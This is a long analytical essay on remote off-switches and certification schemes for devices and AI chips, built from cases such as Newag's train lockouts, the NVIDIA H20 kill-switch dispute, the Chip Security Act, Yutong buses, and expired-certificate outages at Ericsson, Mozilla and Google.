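Newag, a Polish train manufacturer, delivered 11 Impuls passenger trains to the regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie in 2017. Four years later the operator asked for bids on the overhaul required after a million kilometers. Newag bid against two independent workshops and lost to one of them, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS). The contract gave SPS 60 working days for each train, according to the chronology in Newag's white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish Rail Safe?", 2025). Seven months after signing, SPS still could not get the overhauled trains to start, and both SPS and the operator asked Newag to quote a price for helping. RailTarget reported that the operator meanwhile had to change its timetable and find replacement trains, and that SPS faced penalties for each day of delay.

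SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. They copied the software from the trains' onboard computers and decompiled it, turning machine code back into something a person can read. Woźniak's *Newag admits* (2024) reports that the researchers concluded the software contained deliberate locks. The Polish Computer Emergency Response Team, which handles digital security incidents, found their conclusions credible.

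iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* reports that the earliest version of the lock disabled a train after it had stood still for ten days. Trains rarely stand still that long in regular service, but they nearly always do when they are in a workshop for a major overhaul. Later versions waited 21 days and used GPS to check whether the train was at a known workshop. The other independent bidder for the 2021 contract was a workshop named after the town of Mińsk Mazowiecki, and one batch of trains reportedly switched off whenever they passed through the station there, leaving passengers stranded.

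Train 31WE-015 has a lock that depends on the date. The train stops working on November 21, recovers on December 1, stops again on December 21 and recovers on January 1. A program would produce this pattern if its author meant to lock the train on any date from November 21 onward but wrote separate checks for a day of 21 or later and a month of 11 or later. An independent workshop was due to service the train in November 2021.

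These locks work without a message from outside. The rule is already stored on the train, and the train's own clock, odometer or GPS receiver triggers it, so an operator could not have prevented the lockouts by disconnecting every train from every network.

#### Newag's denial

Newag says it has never installed anything meant to cause breakdowns or to stop competitors from servicing its trains. Its spokesperson told Woźniak that the source code contains no such function. In the white paper, Newag argues that it has no motive, because servicing is only about 5 percent of its business and every breakdown harms the reputation it needs to sell new trains. It blames SPS for taking on the work without the necessary software, documentation and license, and the operator for choosing a workshop on price alone.

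Michał Kowalczyk of Dragon Sector told iFixit that Newag had charged about €25,000 for each unlocking, and iFixit puts the market for servicing Impuls trains at about $40 million a year. If those numbers are right, Newag had a motive, though Kowalczyk is one of the people it is suing. His account of two trains still waiting to go to SPS is more telling. They locked up with the same symptoms as the others, although Newag had blamed the failures on bad servicing by SPS. He said Newag got the two trains running without explaining what had been wrong, and when Dragon Sector examined them afterwards, the limit in their software had changed from 10 days to 21.

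Newag has also suggested that the researchers or a competitor tampered with the software. In its lawsuit, however, Newag states that Dragon Sector installed no modified software on the trains. Woźniak takes this as an admission that the researchers could not have added the locks. That inference is sound, but it does not show who added them. The best evidence against Newag is that similar locks appeared on several operators' trains and that Newag's technicians could release them. A representative of another operator, Koleje Mazowieckie, told a parliamentary meeting that only these trains, out of its 23 types of vehicle, had the problem.

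#### How certification protected the lock

Dragon Sector unlocked most of the trains by changing only the settings in their onboard computers, which store settings and programs in different kinds of memory. Changing the programs would have legally required a new certification before the trains could return to public tracks. Changing the settings removed locks that depended on a stored value, but not the lock on 31WE-015, which depended on the date. Koleje Mazowieckie bypassed the location check more simply, by unplugging the GPS receiver.

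Certification serves a good purpose by keeping untested software off the railways, but in this case it also meant that the operator could not lawfully remove a harmful function from its own train without getting approval again. The problem would be worse with a proof-gated device. Its hardware would run only software that the authority had signed, however sensible an unsigned repair might be, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would hinder anyone trying to do what Dragon Sector did. Researchers could still look for hidden rules if the authority published the code and let them confirm that the device was running it.

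After the researchers went public, Newag demanded that operators take the repaired trains out of service, as 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reported. In its white paper, Newag calls for every train with signs of interference to be withdrawn until someone with a license for the control software has checked it. Neither SPS nor Koleje Dolnośląskie had such a license. The demand may well reflect a real concern about safety, but it would also have let Newag, or a firm it had approved, decide whether trains repaired by a competitor could return to service.

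#### Where the cases stand

Newag has brought two lawsuits against SPS and the Dragon Sector researchers. It is seeking 6.45 million złoty (about $1.7 million) in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and 5.1 million złoty (about $1.4 million) in Gdańsk for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights. The Warsaw case opened on August 28, 2024, and the judge rejected Newag's request to hold the trial in private. Both cases were still pending when iFixit reported on them. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reported that SPS was planning a counterclaim.

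Much of the copyright dispute depends on what counts as a repair. The EU's highest court has ruled that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors, including by disabling a function that interferes with its operation. Newag replies that the researchers only changed a setting, so they corrected no error and didn't need to decompile anything. It also denies that the operator or SPS lawfully held the software. If the court hearing the case accepts the first argument, researchers who find the least intrusive way to unlock a machine could be in a weaker legal position than those who rewrite its software.

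Public bodies have moved slowly. According to Newag, Poland's competition office declined to open a case in 2022 because it considered the matter a private dispute over access to the control system. Krechetov and Savenkova reported two years later that the competition authority and prosecutors had taken the matter up. On March 26, 2024, the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began an audit of a contract for 17 Newag trains in another region. According to its notice, *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*, the audit, which is not a finding of wrongdoing, concerns possible technical measures to limit competition in servicing. Meanwhile, iFixit reported that three more trains had locked up, and that Newag at first refused to unlock them but then gave in.

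### Functions removed after the sale

Manufacturers and sellers also use a device's connection to take back part of what they sold. In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers because the company that put them on sale did not have the rights. Amazon refunded the price. Its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the decision stupid and apologized, and Amazon later offered to restore the books. A student sued because the deletion had made notes on the book useless. Amazon settled for $150,000 and agreed to limits on future deletions.

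A decade later Tesla sold a used Model S to a dealer at auction, with its driver-assistance features working. The dealer advertised the features and sold the car. Tesla had meanwhile decided in a review that nobody had paid for them and removed them with a software update. When the new owner complained, Tesla offered to sell them back for $8,000. It restored them in February 2020, after the car site *Jalopnik* had published the story. The owner had bought the car without dealing with Tesla and could not have known that the company's records did not match the dealer's advertisement.

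After its bankruptcy in 2025, the smart-home company Futurehome told roughly 30,000 customers that they would have to pay a new subscription of $117 a year (Komando, 2026, *You bought it. They can still switch it off*). A firmware update would reduce the control hubs of those who did not pay to little more than a manual switch. Komando also describes HP's subscription ink, which stops printing when the customer cancels, even if the cartridge is full. HP's customers agreed to the subscription when they signed up, but Futurehome's had bought their hubs before the fee existed. Devices can also lose functions when a manufacturer shuts down its servers, as Belkin did in January 2026 for older Wemo smart plugs.

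### Who held the switch, and who could undo it

| Case | Who held the switch | Trigger | Who was hit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melitopol machinery, 2022 | The dealer or a manufacturer; accounts differ | Theft | Thieves | Trying to break the lock, or selling parts |
| Phone activation locks, since 2013 | The owner, through the manufacturer's servers | Loss or theft | Thieves, and some buyers of used phones | The owner's password |
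| Texas cars, 2010 | The dealership; a former employee got access | A grudge | Over 100 customers | The dealership reset its passwords |
| Newag trains, from 2022 | Newag, according to Dragon Sector; Newag denies it | Days standing still, location or date | Operators, passengers and a rival workshop | Paying Newag, or hiring researchers |
| Kindle books, 2009 | Amazon | A seller without the rights | Readers who had paid | Refund, apology and a settlement |
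| Tesla Model S, 2019–20 | Tesla | A review of what earlier owners had paid for | A later owner | Restored after press coverage |
| Futurehome hubs, 2025 | Futurehome | Refusal to pay a new fee | Up to about 30,000 customers | Paying the fee |

In most of these cases, the person who lost the use of a device had broken no rule. The switch was attached to the device, so it affected whoever had the device at the time, whether or not they were the intended target. Tesla's dispute was with the car's earlier sellers, and Amazon's was with a publisher.

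The remedies depended heavily on publicity or on the goodwill of whoever controlled the off-switch. None of the people affected could go to a standing body that would hear a complaint and order the device turned back on within days. The Polish train operators came closest to helping themselves, but they needed expert reverse engineers, whom a train operator can afford and the buyer of a $200 hub cannot. Newag then sued the engineers.

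### What a certifying authority could do with the same power

A farmer who distrusts one manufacturer can buy from another, at some cost. Changing brands would not help if the law required every DNA synthesizer or AI chip to have the same certifying authority's permission. Abuse by that authority would be a way of governing people rather than a commercial nuisance.

**Punishing a user.** The authority could refuse to renew the license of a laboratory that had criticized it, or of a newspaper whose drones had filmed something embarrassing. In a small but clear precedent from April 2017, the founder of Garadget, which makes an internet-connected garage door controller, cut off a customer's unit from the company's server after the customer posted an angry complaint and a one-star review. The company restored the connection after the story spread. A certifying authority would be less likely to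 announce its reason. It could delay the application or ask for more documents until the old license ran out, and the owner would have trouble proving that this was retaliation rather than ordinary bureaucracy.

**Extracting concessions by threat.** The cases include a commercial example of such a threat, since Futurehome's customers had to choose between paying and losing functions. A threat would cost the authority almost nothing to make, and it can be worth far more when the device is expensive. Suppose that stopping a data center would cost its owner $2 million a day, and that the owner would need 60 days to find other equipment. A refusal to renew would then cost the owner $120 million. If the owner thought there was a one in ten chance of a refusal, it would come out ahead, on average, by giving up anything worth less than $12 million to avoid it.

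If the owner gives in, no device stops, so the episode would not appear in outage statistics or in a public log of every stop order and refused license. The same is true when the user is a country that depends on another country's authority, and even an unspoken threat can then affect what its government is willing to do. None of the companies described here was a certifying authority, so the claim that one would behave like this is an inference.

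If Dragon Sector is right, the Newag case would be the closest precedent for using certification to exclude rivals, because the locks on the trains made independent workshops look incompetent and sent their customers back to the manufacturer. An authority could produce the same effect openly by writing a technical requirement that only one company's products met, or by accepting safety reviews only from firms it favored. It would be most tempted to do this when it also sells something to the people it certifies, or when its staff come from the largest manufacturers. This would also be harder to expose than a hidden GPS check, because a biased requirement can be legal and have a plausible safety argument.

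An authority could target one owner by withdrawing the certificate for a whole model. Suppose 5,000 drones of one model are in use and an activist group flies 20 of them. The authority has no lawful ground to stop the group, so it announces a concern about the model's battery and revokes the certificate for all 5,000. Over the next week it grants exemptions to farmers, surveyors and the police, but keeps the group's application under review. A court would find it hard to intervene, because the decision names nobody and rests on a technical judgment that judges are reluctant to question.

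This is inference, since none of the cases is an example of it. Parts of it do have precedents, and in each the measure affected, or would have affected, far more people than were involved in the dispute. Amazon removed two books from every customer who had bought them in order to deal with one unauthorized seller. The former employee in Austin disabled the cars of more than 100 strangers to harm one dealership. Newag worded its proposal to withdraw every train with signs of interference as a general safety rule, though the trains most obviously affected were those that a competitor's experts had repaired.

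A model-wide withdrawal is riskier for the authority than the other abuses because it angers thousands of owners at once, and some of them will be powerful enough to demand the evidence about the battery. The exemptions make it practical by quieting the other owners while the target stays grounded. Investigators who suspect this kind of abuse would do well to examine who received an exemption and how quickly, as well as the stated defect.

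## How buyers and governments react to a suspected off-switch

Suspicion of an off-switch can change what a country buys even if nobody finds one. A government considering another country's chips for its data centers has to ask whether someone abroad could stop them during a dispute. It usually can't inspect the chips closely enough to rule that out. Asking the manufacturer helps little, because it would probably deny having a switch whether or not one existed.

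### China and the H20

The H20 is an AI chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, with performance limited to meet US export rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. About two weeks later, on July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over concerns that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

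TRT World reported that China's regulator gave two reasons for summoning NVIDIA over backdoor risks in its H20 chip. US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The regulator told NVIDIA to explain the risk and submit documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

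The first reason was accurate, since members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. The second was much weaker, because the regulator named no experts and published no test of an H20. Researchers such as Petrie had argued that manufacturers could add licensing to AI chips, which is very different from finding an off-switch in chips already on sale. NVIDIA replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors (hidden ways into a system) that would let anyone control them remotely, and nobody has published evidence that they do.

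In August 2025, news agencies reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid NVIDIA's H20 chip, especially for government work, and that NVIDIA had asked some suppliers to pause work on it. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centers would have to use Chinese AI chips.

Suspicion was probably only part of the reason. China had been trying to replace American chips for years, and the *Financial Times* reported that officials had taken offense when the US commerce secretary said China was getting only America's fourth-best chip. The security complaint may have been partly a pretext, and if so a convenient one, because American lawmakers had supplied part of it and NVIDIA had no practical way to disprove the rest.

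### NVIDIA's case against built-in switches

NVIDIA set out its position a few days later in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. The post was aimed at Washington as well as Beijing, since it opposed American proposals to require off-switches.

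NVIDIA's main argument is that a built-in switch is a single point of failure. Its GPUs run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as AI data centers. If they all had the same switch, an attacker who learned to operate it could stop them all. Good security uses several layers of protection so that no single flaw can bring down a system. A hardware switch would be a flaw that the owner could never remove. NVIDIA rejects the comparison with phone locks because those are optional and controlled by the user. It compares a chip with a switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. A former employee of the Austin dealership abused a very similar control.

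The post also cites the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. Officials kept copies of the keys so that they could listen in. NVIDIA points out that researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. It did not let outsiders in, so it is poor evidence that attackers would take over an off-switch. Clipper is better evidence of how buyers might react, since few people wanted a phone with a government key in it. The government had given up on the chip by 1996.

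### The reply, and what an expiring license leaves unanswered

Supporters of chip controls reply that a check need not give anyone access to the chip. To verify a chip's location, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 750 kilometers away. The exchange shows roughly where the chip is but gives the server no control over what it does.

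Expiring licenses can also work offline, as in Petrie's designs, so the authority never has to communicate with the chip directly. They also limit what a hacker could do with a stolen key. An attacker with the key that signs stop orders could halt a whole fleet as fast as the network delivered the messages, whereas one with the key that signs licenses could only issue more of them, which would keep chips running that ought to stop. To halt the fleet, the second attacker would have to block renewals until the existing licenses ran out, and the owners might notice in time to respond. NVIDIA's claim that a switch would be a gift to hackers is therefore too broad, although a bug in the license check could still be dangerous.

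The reply is much less reassuring to a buyer who distrusts the authority that issues the licenses, because that authority can stop a chip without any access to it by not renewing its license. A Chinese ministry would gain little from an assurance that Washington could not connect to its chips if those chips needed a new signature from Washington every week. The issuer would also remain a single point of failure.

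A location check cannot disable a chip by itself. Whether it is harmless depends on what the authority does with the result. If a chip is in the wrong country, the authority could revoke its license, withhold software updates or stop its owner from buying more.

In December 2025, NVIDIA described its new monitoring software as an optional service and repeated that its GPUs had no kill switches. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, for neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the US. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. It already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's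 view that the wider export compliance program was a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

Fleet Intelligence monitors chips and cannot switch them off, so the announcement does not contradict the 2025 post on that point. But the post had defended software tools by saying that customers knew about them and consented. About sixteen months later, foreign neoclouds could no longer refuse Fleet Intelligence. A cautious buyer will consider what a supplier could require later as well as what a device does when bought.

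### What the Chip Security Act would allow

The bill that China's regulator had alluded to has since changed a good deal. The original version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements untested and possibly infeasible. NVIDIA's representatives had privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, that the tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing.

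A House committee approved a looser version that month, and in June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered similar language for the annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism could be a location check, a regular audit of the site, or a signed statement from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for. The section would neither direct the secretary to demand a location check that needed physical changes to the hardware nor rule one out. CBO (2026), the budget office of Congress, expected enforcement of the House bill to require only ten more full-time employees.

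The June text neither requires nor forbids off-switches. Under one clause, nothing in the section directs the secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing restricts a device to a set area.) The clause still leaves the secretary free to choose such mechanisms, and another clause preserves the government's existing powers under export law.

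The amendment would also have the secretary study stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent unauthorized use of the chips, and would let the secretary require those found appropriate. A future secretary could argue that an off-switch is a way to prevent unauthorized use. Opponents would answer that Congress had specifically said it was not asking for kill switches, and a court might agree. A foreign buyer planning to use the chips for five years would have to allow for either outcome.

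The scheme would ordinarily fail open. If a mechanism could not confirm a chip's location, the rules might require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security after a reasonable time for repairs, but the chip would keep running in the meantime. This makes the bill much less threatening to an honest owner than any licensing proposal, but also less effective against smugglers. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version provides for periodic audits but doesn't make them random, so a dishonest owner with advance notice could move things before the inspectors came.

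None of these requirements would apply to chips inside the United States. That is natural for an export law, but foreign owners would be accepting checks that American owners did not face. Beijing denounced the Act and two other export measures as a threat to global supply chains after Congress moved to put them into the defense bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026).

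The Act was still not law on December 4, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that by December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach the three measures to the defense bill. Negotiators expected to release the bill within days. Faisal says the Act requires location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the June text, but the kill-switch clause could still change before the final version comes out.

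### A bus inside a mountain

Buyers of other equipment have also worried about an off-switch, and one of them tested for it. In 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding county, drove two electric buses into an isolated chamber inside a mountain, where outside signals would not interfere. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL.

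Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus through a mobile connection to install software updates and diagnose faults. The connection gave access to the system that controls the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates this way. Ruter also found that the Yutong bus's cameras were not connected to the internet, and it reported no case of Yutong misusing its access. Yutong said it followed local law and used data from its buses for maintenance and improvements.

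The access Ruter described is common in modern vehicles. Tesla used the same kind of connection to remove functions from a car it had already sold. Who controls the connection matters to a transport authority because a manufacturer that can install new software can usually install software that stops the vehicle.

Ruter kept the buses in service. All their outside communication passed through one point, so Ruter could disconnect them if necessary, though they would then stop receiving remote updates. It announced stricter security requirements for future purchases and began work on firewalls to keep control of the buses local. It also planned to delay incoming signals so that its staff could examine updates before the buses received them. Movia, a Danish operator with 262 Yutong buses, started looking for ways to fix the same weakness.

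### Radios in solar inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Many inverters connect to the internet for maintenance, and utilities usually put them behind firewalls. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts who took equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and undocumented cellular radios in some Chinese batteries. Such a radio could let someone bypass the utility's firewall.

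The public evidence is thin. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers, and it could not determine how many devices the experts had examined. Nobody published a test showing what the radios could do. The US Department of Energy said that undocumented functions might not be malicious, but buyers needed to know about them. An innocent explanation is possible, such as a manufacturer using one circuit board for several products, though Reuters's sources did not offer one.

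There was better evidence that owners could lose the use of their equipment because of a dispute between companies. In November 2024 someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, without relying on a secret radio. Reuters connected the incident to a commercial dispute between the Chinese manufacturer Deye and the American supplier Sol-Ark.

Reuters's sources said that Florida's largest utility was trying to buy fewer Chinese inverters. In August 2025 the US Federal Highway Administration advised states to scan solar-powered road equipment, such as traffic cameras and weather stations, for hidden radios. Lithuania's parliament had already passed a law in November 2024 to keep Chinese companies from remotely controlling solar, wind and storage sites above 100 kilowatts. Owners could keep Chinese equipment as long as they cut off that access, though this would be hard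 to do with an undocumented radio that nobody knew about.

### The F-35

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and European politicians began to ask whether it could also ground the F-35 fighters it had sold to their air forces. A representative of the German defense company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that a kill switch was more than a rumor. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 program replied that there was no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defense said that the F-35 was not a remotely controlled aircraft. Nobody has publicly produced evidence of a kill switch.

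The United States would hardly need an off-switch in the F-35, because foreign operators depend on Washington for software updates, a shared supply of spare parts, and the data files that help the aircraft recognize enemy radars. If Washington withheld all of this, the planes could still take off the next morning. Over the following weeks and months, more of them would be waiting for parts, and their threat data would go out of date. Searching the aircraft's software for a stop command would not reveal this dependence.

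Despite this, several governments decided to buy more F-35s. Britain announced in June 2025 that it would buy 12, and Denmark decided in October to add 16 to its fleet, even though it was in a dispute with Washington over Greenland. The chairman of the Danish parliament's defense committee had said in March that he regretted his part in the original purchase. In August, Spain ruled out the F-35 in favor of European aircraft, though it also wanted to spend most of its new defense money in Europe. Canada ordered a review of its plan to buy 88.

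### Why the evidence did not decide the reaction

The bus case had the clearest public evidence of a manufacturer's access, but Ruter reacted fairly mildly. The inverter report had much weaker evidence but led at least some buyers to look for other suppliers. F-35 buyers knew they depended on the United States, and several increased that dependence.

Buyers seem to have reacted differently because they had different options. Ruter could find the connection and firewall it. A utility that had heard only about an unnamed manufacturer's hidden radio had nothing specific to fix, but it could buy inverters from another country. European air forces could not fix the F-35's dependence, and no European manufacturer had a comparable stealth fighter to sell them.

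AI chips are more like the F-35 than the bus, because a buyer cannot inspect a chip's billions of transistors the way Ruter inspected a bus, and the best alternatives are noticeably worse. China has accepted worse chips in some of its data centers, partly because it hopes to make better ones.

### How suspicion shrinks a certification scheme

Suppose a ministry can choose between a certified foreign system and an uncertified domestic one. The foreign system would save it $50 million over its lifetime, but losing the system in a crisis would cost $2 billion. The domestic system has the lower expected cost if the ministry puts the chance of being cut off above 2.5 percent. An ally of the certifying country might put the chance at 0.1 percent and buy the certified system, while a rival might put it at 10 percent and refuse.

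The scheme would then keep the allies but lose the rivals, whose devices its designers may most want to cover. Each sale to a domestic manufacturer also gives that manufacturer money and experience it can use to improve. If the saving from the foreign system later fell to $10 million, a 0.5 percent chance of being cut off would be enough to make a buyer leave, and some of the less trusting allies might leave too. Other countries, and anyone the authority had refused, could then buy the uncertified devices.

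This is a serious problem for the provable-contracts proposal, because the proposal assumes an adversary who will find any gap. If 95 percent of DNA synthesizers required a proof of safety, a terrorist group would look for one of the other 5 percent. A scheme for controlling large AI training runs might still work with some uncertified chips, since such a run needs thousands of them, but it would not work if a country with its own large chip industry stayed outside.

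NVIDIA has an obvious commercial interest in opposing off-switches, but its warning that they would damage trust in American technology is better supported than its claim that attackers would inevitably take them over. A supplier with no serious competitor can impose considerable dependence on its customers, as the F-35 shows, but that dependence also gives them a reason to develop a competitor. Sharing control of the signing keys among several countries might reassure some customers. An assurance from the manufacturer will do less, because a buyer who already distrusts the authority has no reason to consider only what the device can do today.

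## When a whole fleet stops by accident

A permission system can also stop devices when nobody wants it to. A device may lose its connection to the authority, a certificate it relies on may expire, the authority may break its own servers with a faulty update, or the device's clock may be wrong. All four have happened to ordinary products, and most of the devices that stopped were mechanically sound.

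### A lost connection

On November 28, 2025, service calls from Porsche owners began to rise at Rolf, Russia's largest group of car dealerships. Some cars would not start, and others started but then stalled. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* reported hundreds of immobilized cars in Moscow, Krasnodar and other cities. They all had Porsche's factory-installed Vehicle Tracking System, an anti-theft module that relies on satellite positioning and the mobile phone network. According to The Independent's *Porsches across Russia suddenly stop working*, the problem could affect any model built after 2013 with this module. Preliminary data in Red Hot Cyber's *Porsche Russia Alarm Issues Spark Widespread Vehicle Immobilization* (2025) suggest that most of the affected cars were built before 2020.

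The module immobilizes the engine when it loses its satellite link, because a car thief might be jamming its signals. The car therefore fails closed, apparently with little or no grace period. This is a sensible response to jamming, but the module cannot distinguish jamming from any other cause of lost contact.

Rolf's mechanics got cars running by resetting or removing the module, which sometimes meant dismantling much of the dashboard, according to Ynet's *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert*. Some owners restarted their cars by disconnecting the battery for about ten hours. Other cars still wouldn't start after several attempts. Because people had to fix the cars one by one, the outage ended at different times for different owners.

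A Rolf representative told the Russian news site RBC that someone might have done this deliberately, but gave no evidence, and none has emerged since. The suspicion was natural because Porsche had stopped delivering cars to Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. According to heise online's *Porsche in Russia*, the company replied that the Russian cars had a country-specific version of the system, for which its headquarters was not responsible, and that other markets were unaffected. The Register's *Porsche panic in Russia as cars mysteriously bricked* reported that headquarters could not diagnose the fault and that local subsidiaries or dealers normally run such systems. Nobody has published a confirmed cause. Security experts doubted that it was an attack, and other experts cited by Ynet suspected that regional servers had collapsed for lack of maintenance or that military jamming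 had blocked the satellite signals.

An accident is the more likely explanation. Red Hot Cyber noted that owners had complained of stalling engines for years before the problem became widespread. Porsche had also described similar breakdowns to its workshops in North America, where nobody had a political reason to stop the cars. Its bulletin *Various Vehicles with 3G VTS* (2022) warned that a malfunctioning tracking module could keep an engine from starting until a workshop intervened. A second bulletin, *VTS Remote Services Fail due to False 3G* (2023), covered modules that got stuck searching for a 3G network that no longer existed, although the only symptom it listed was the loss of remote services.

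The bulletins show that the module could stop a healthy car by itself, but they do not explain why hundreds of cars failed within days of one another. That timing suggests that something the cars shared had failed, such as a server or a data contract. Local jamming seems less likely, since Moscow and Krasnodar are more than 1,000 kilometers apart.

Another bulletin, Porsche's *Engine Will Not Start* (2023), acknowledged that some versions of the module's software could register vibration as theft. A workshop could get the car running again by updating the software or replacing the module. Tegmark and Omohundro want tamper sensors in proof-gated devices, and a chip that had erased its keys after a similar false alarm would be much harder to restore.

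Jamming is also common in Israel, but Ynet reported that most systems installed there do not cut the engine merely because the signal is lost, largely for safety reasons. Instead, they alert an operations center when they detect jamming. This lets drivers in a war zone get home, although it also gives a thief with a jammer a head start.

### Expired certificates

Three large technology companies have disabled, or very probably disabled, their customers' equipment by letting a certificate expire. This ought to be the easiest failure to prevent, because a certificate includes its end date when it is issued.

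#### Ericsson and O2, 2018

At 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, the British mobile network O2 lost its data services because of a failure in Ericsson software that manages phones' connections as they move around the network. Ericsson said that day in *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) that the main cause appeared to be an expired certificate in two versions of the software, which operators in several countries were using.

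The British communications regulator, Ofcom, investigated, and its *O2 network outage* (2019) found that the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, who at times could not make calls or receive messages either. iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* put the British total at around 32 million, including customers of other companies on O2's network. It also reported that tens of millions of SoftBank customers in Japan lost service that afternoon. 4:30 in the morning in London is 1:30 in the afternoon in Tokyo, so the two networks probably failed at the same moment. Daffron and Quantrill (2018), in *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage*, counted more than 11 affected countries.

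Ericsson had hardcoded the certificate, writing it into the software itself instead of storing it where an operator could see and replace it. O2 had a crisis team working within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took around 12 hours. Ofcom cleared O2 of any breach. Ericsson had never told O2 that the certificate was a risk, and O2's tests of new software were not designed to find that kind of error. An ordinary test in November would have found nothing, because the software still worked. Spare equipment would not have helped either if it ran the same version with the same certificate.

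#### Firefox add-ons, 2019

Add-ons are small programs that extend a browser, such as ad blockers. Since 2015, Mozilla has required a digital signature on every add-on for its Firefox browser. Malicious add-ons had been a serious problem, and signing lets Mozilla enforce a minimum standard of review. Like many organizations, Mozilla keeps its most important key, the root, offline in a secure device. Every few years it uses this key to sign an intermediate certificate, which is used for everyday signing. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that each of more than 15,000 add-ons had its own certificate, but nearly all depended on the same intermediate certificate.

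The intermediate certificate expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on May 4, 2019. Firefox checks a user's add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a time that varies from user to user, so some people lost their add-ons immediately and others much later. Mozilla sent out a change that suppressed the check, to protect browsers that had not yet run it. It began distributing a proper fix less than nine hours after it noticed the problem. If the checks were spread evenly over the day and no browser had received the earlier change, about 36 percent of users would have lost their add-ons by then.

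Mozilla fixed the problem by issuing a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, which made the existing add-ons valid again without changing them. To create it, an engineer had to drive to where Mozilla kept the root key. Most users then waited another 6 to 12 hours for their browsers to receive the certificate.

Before the intermediate certificate used to sign Firefox add-ons expired, Mozilla had already generated a replacement and planned to deploy it (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019, *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*). The teams that ran the signing servers knew the old certificate was about to expire, but they believed that Firefox did not check the dates of signing certificates. The browser teams knew that Firefox ignored the dates on the add-ons' own certificates, and may not have realized that it still checked the intermediate one. The testers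 did not know that anything needed testing. As a result, add-ons stopped working for millions of people.

Saint-Andre and Miller recommend setting the clocks on some test machines to future dates. This takes little effort, and it might have caught Ericsson's error too. They also ask whether it would have been enough for a signature to be valid when Mozilla made it. Under that rule, the expiry would have stopped Mozilla from approving new add-ons but left the old ones working. But someone who stole the expired key could sign a harmful add-on and backdate it, unless a separate trusted service recorded the time of each signature.

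#### Chromecasts, 2025

On March 9, 2025, owners of Google's second-generation Chromecast, a small device that plays video from a phone on a television, began to see an error message that the device was untrusted. The Chromecast Audio had the same problem. Thomson (2025), writing in The Register, reported that an intermediate certificate for these products had expired at 16:44 UTC that day, after ten years. Users and independent researchers found the cause, according to CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices, but there's a catch* (2025).

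Google's account is much less informative than Ericsson's or Mozilla's. In updates on its support forum, Google (2025) said on March 11 that it had identified the cause, but the updates did not name the cause or include the number of devices that had failed. The trouble started when the certificate expired, so there is little doubt that the certificate was the cause.

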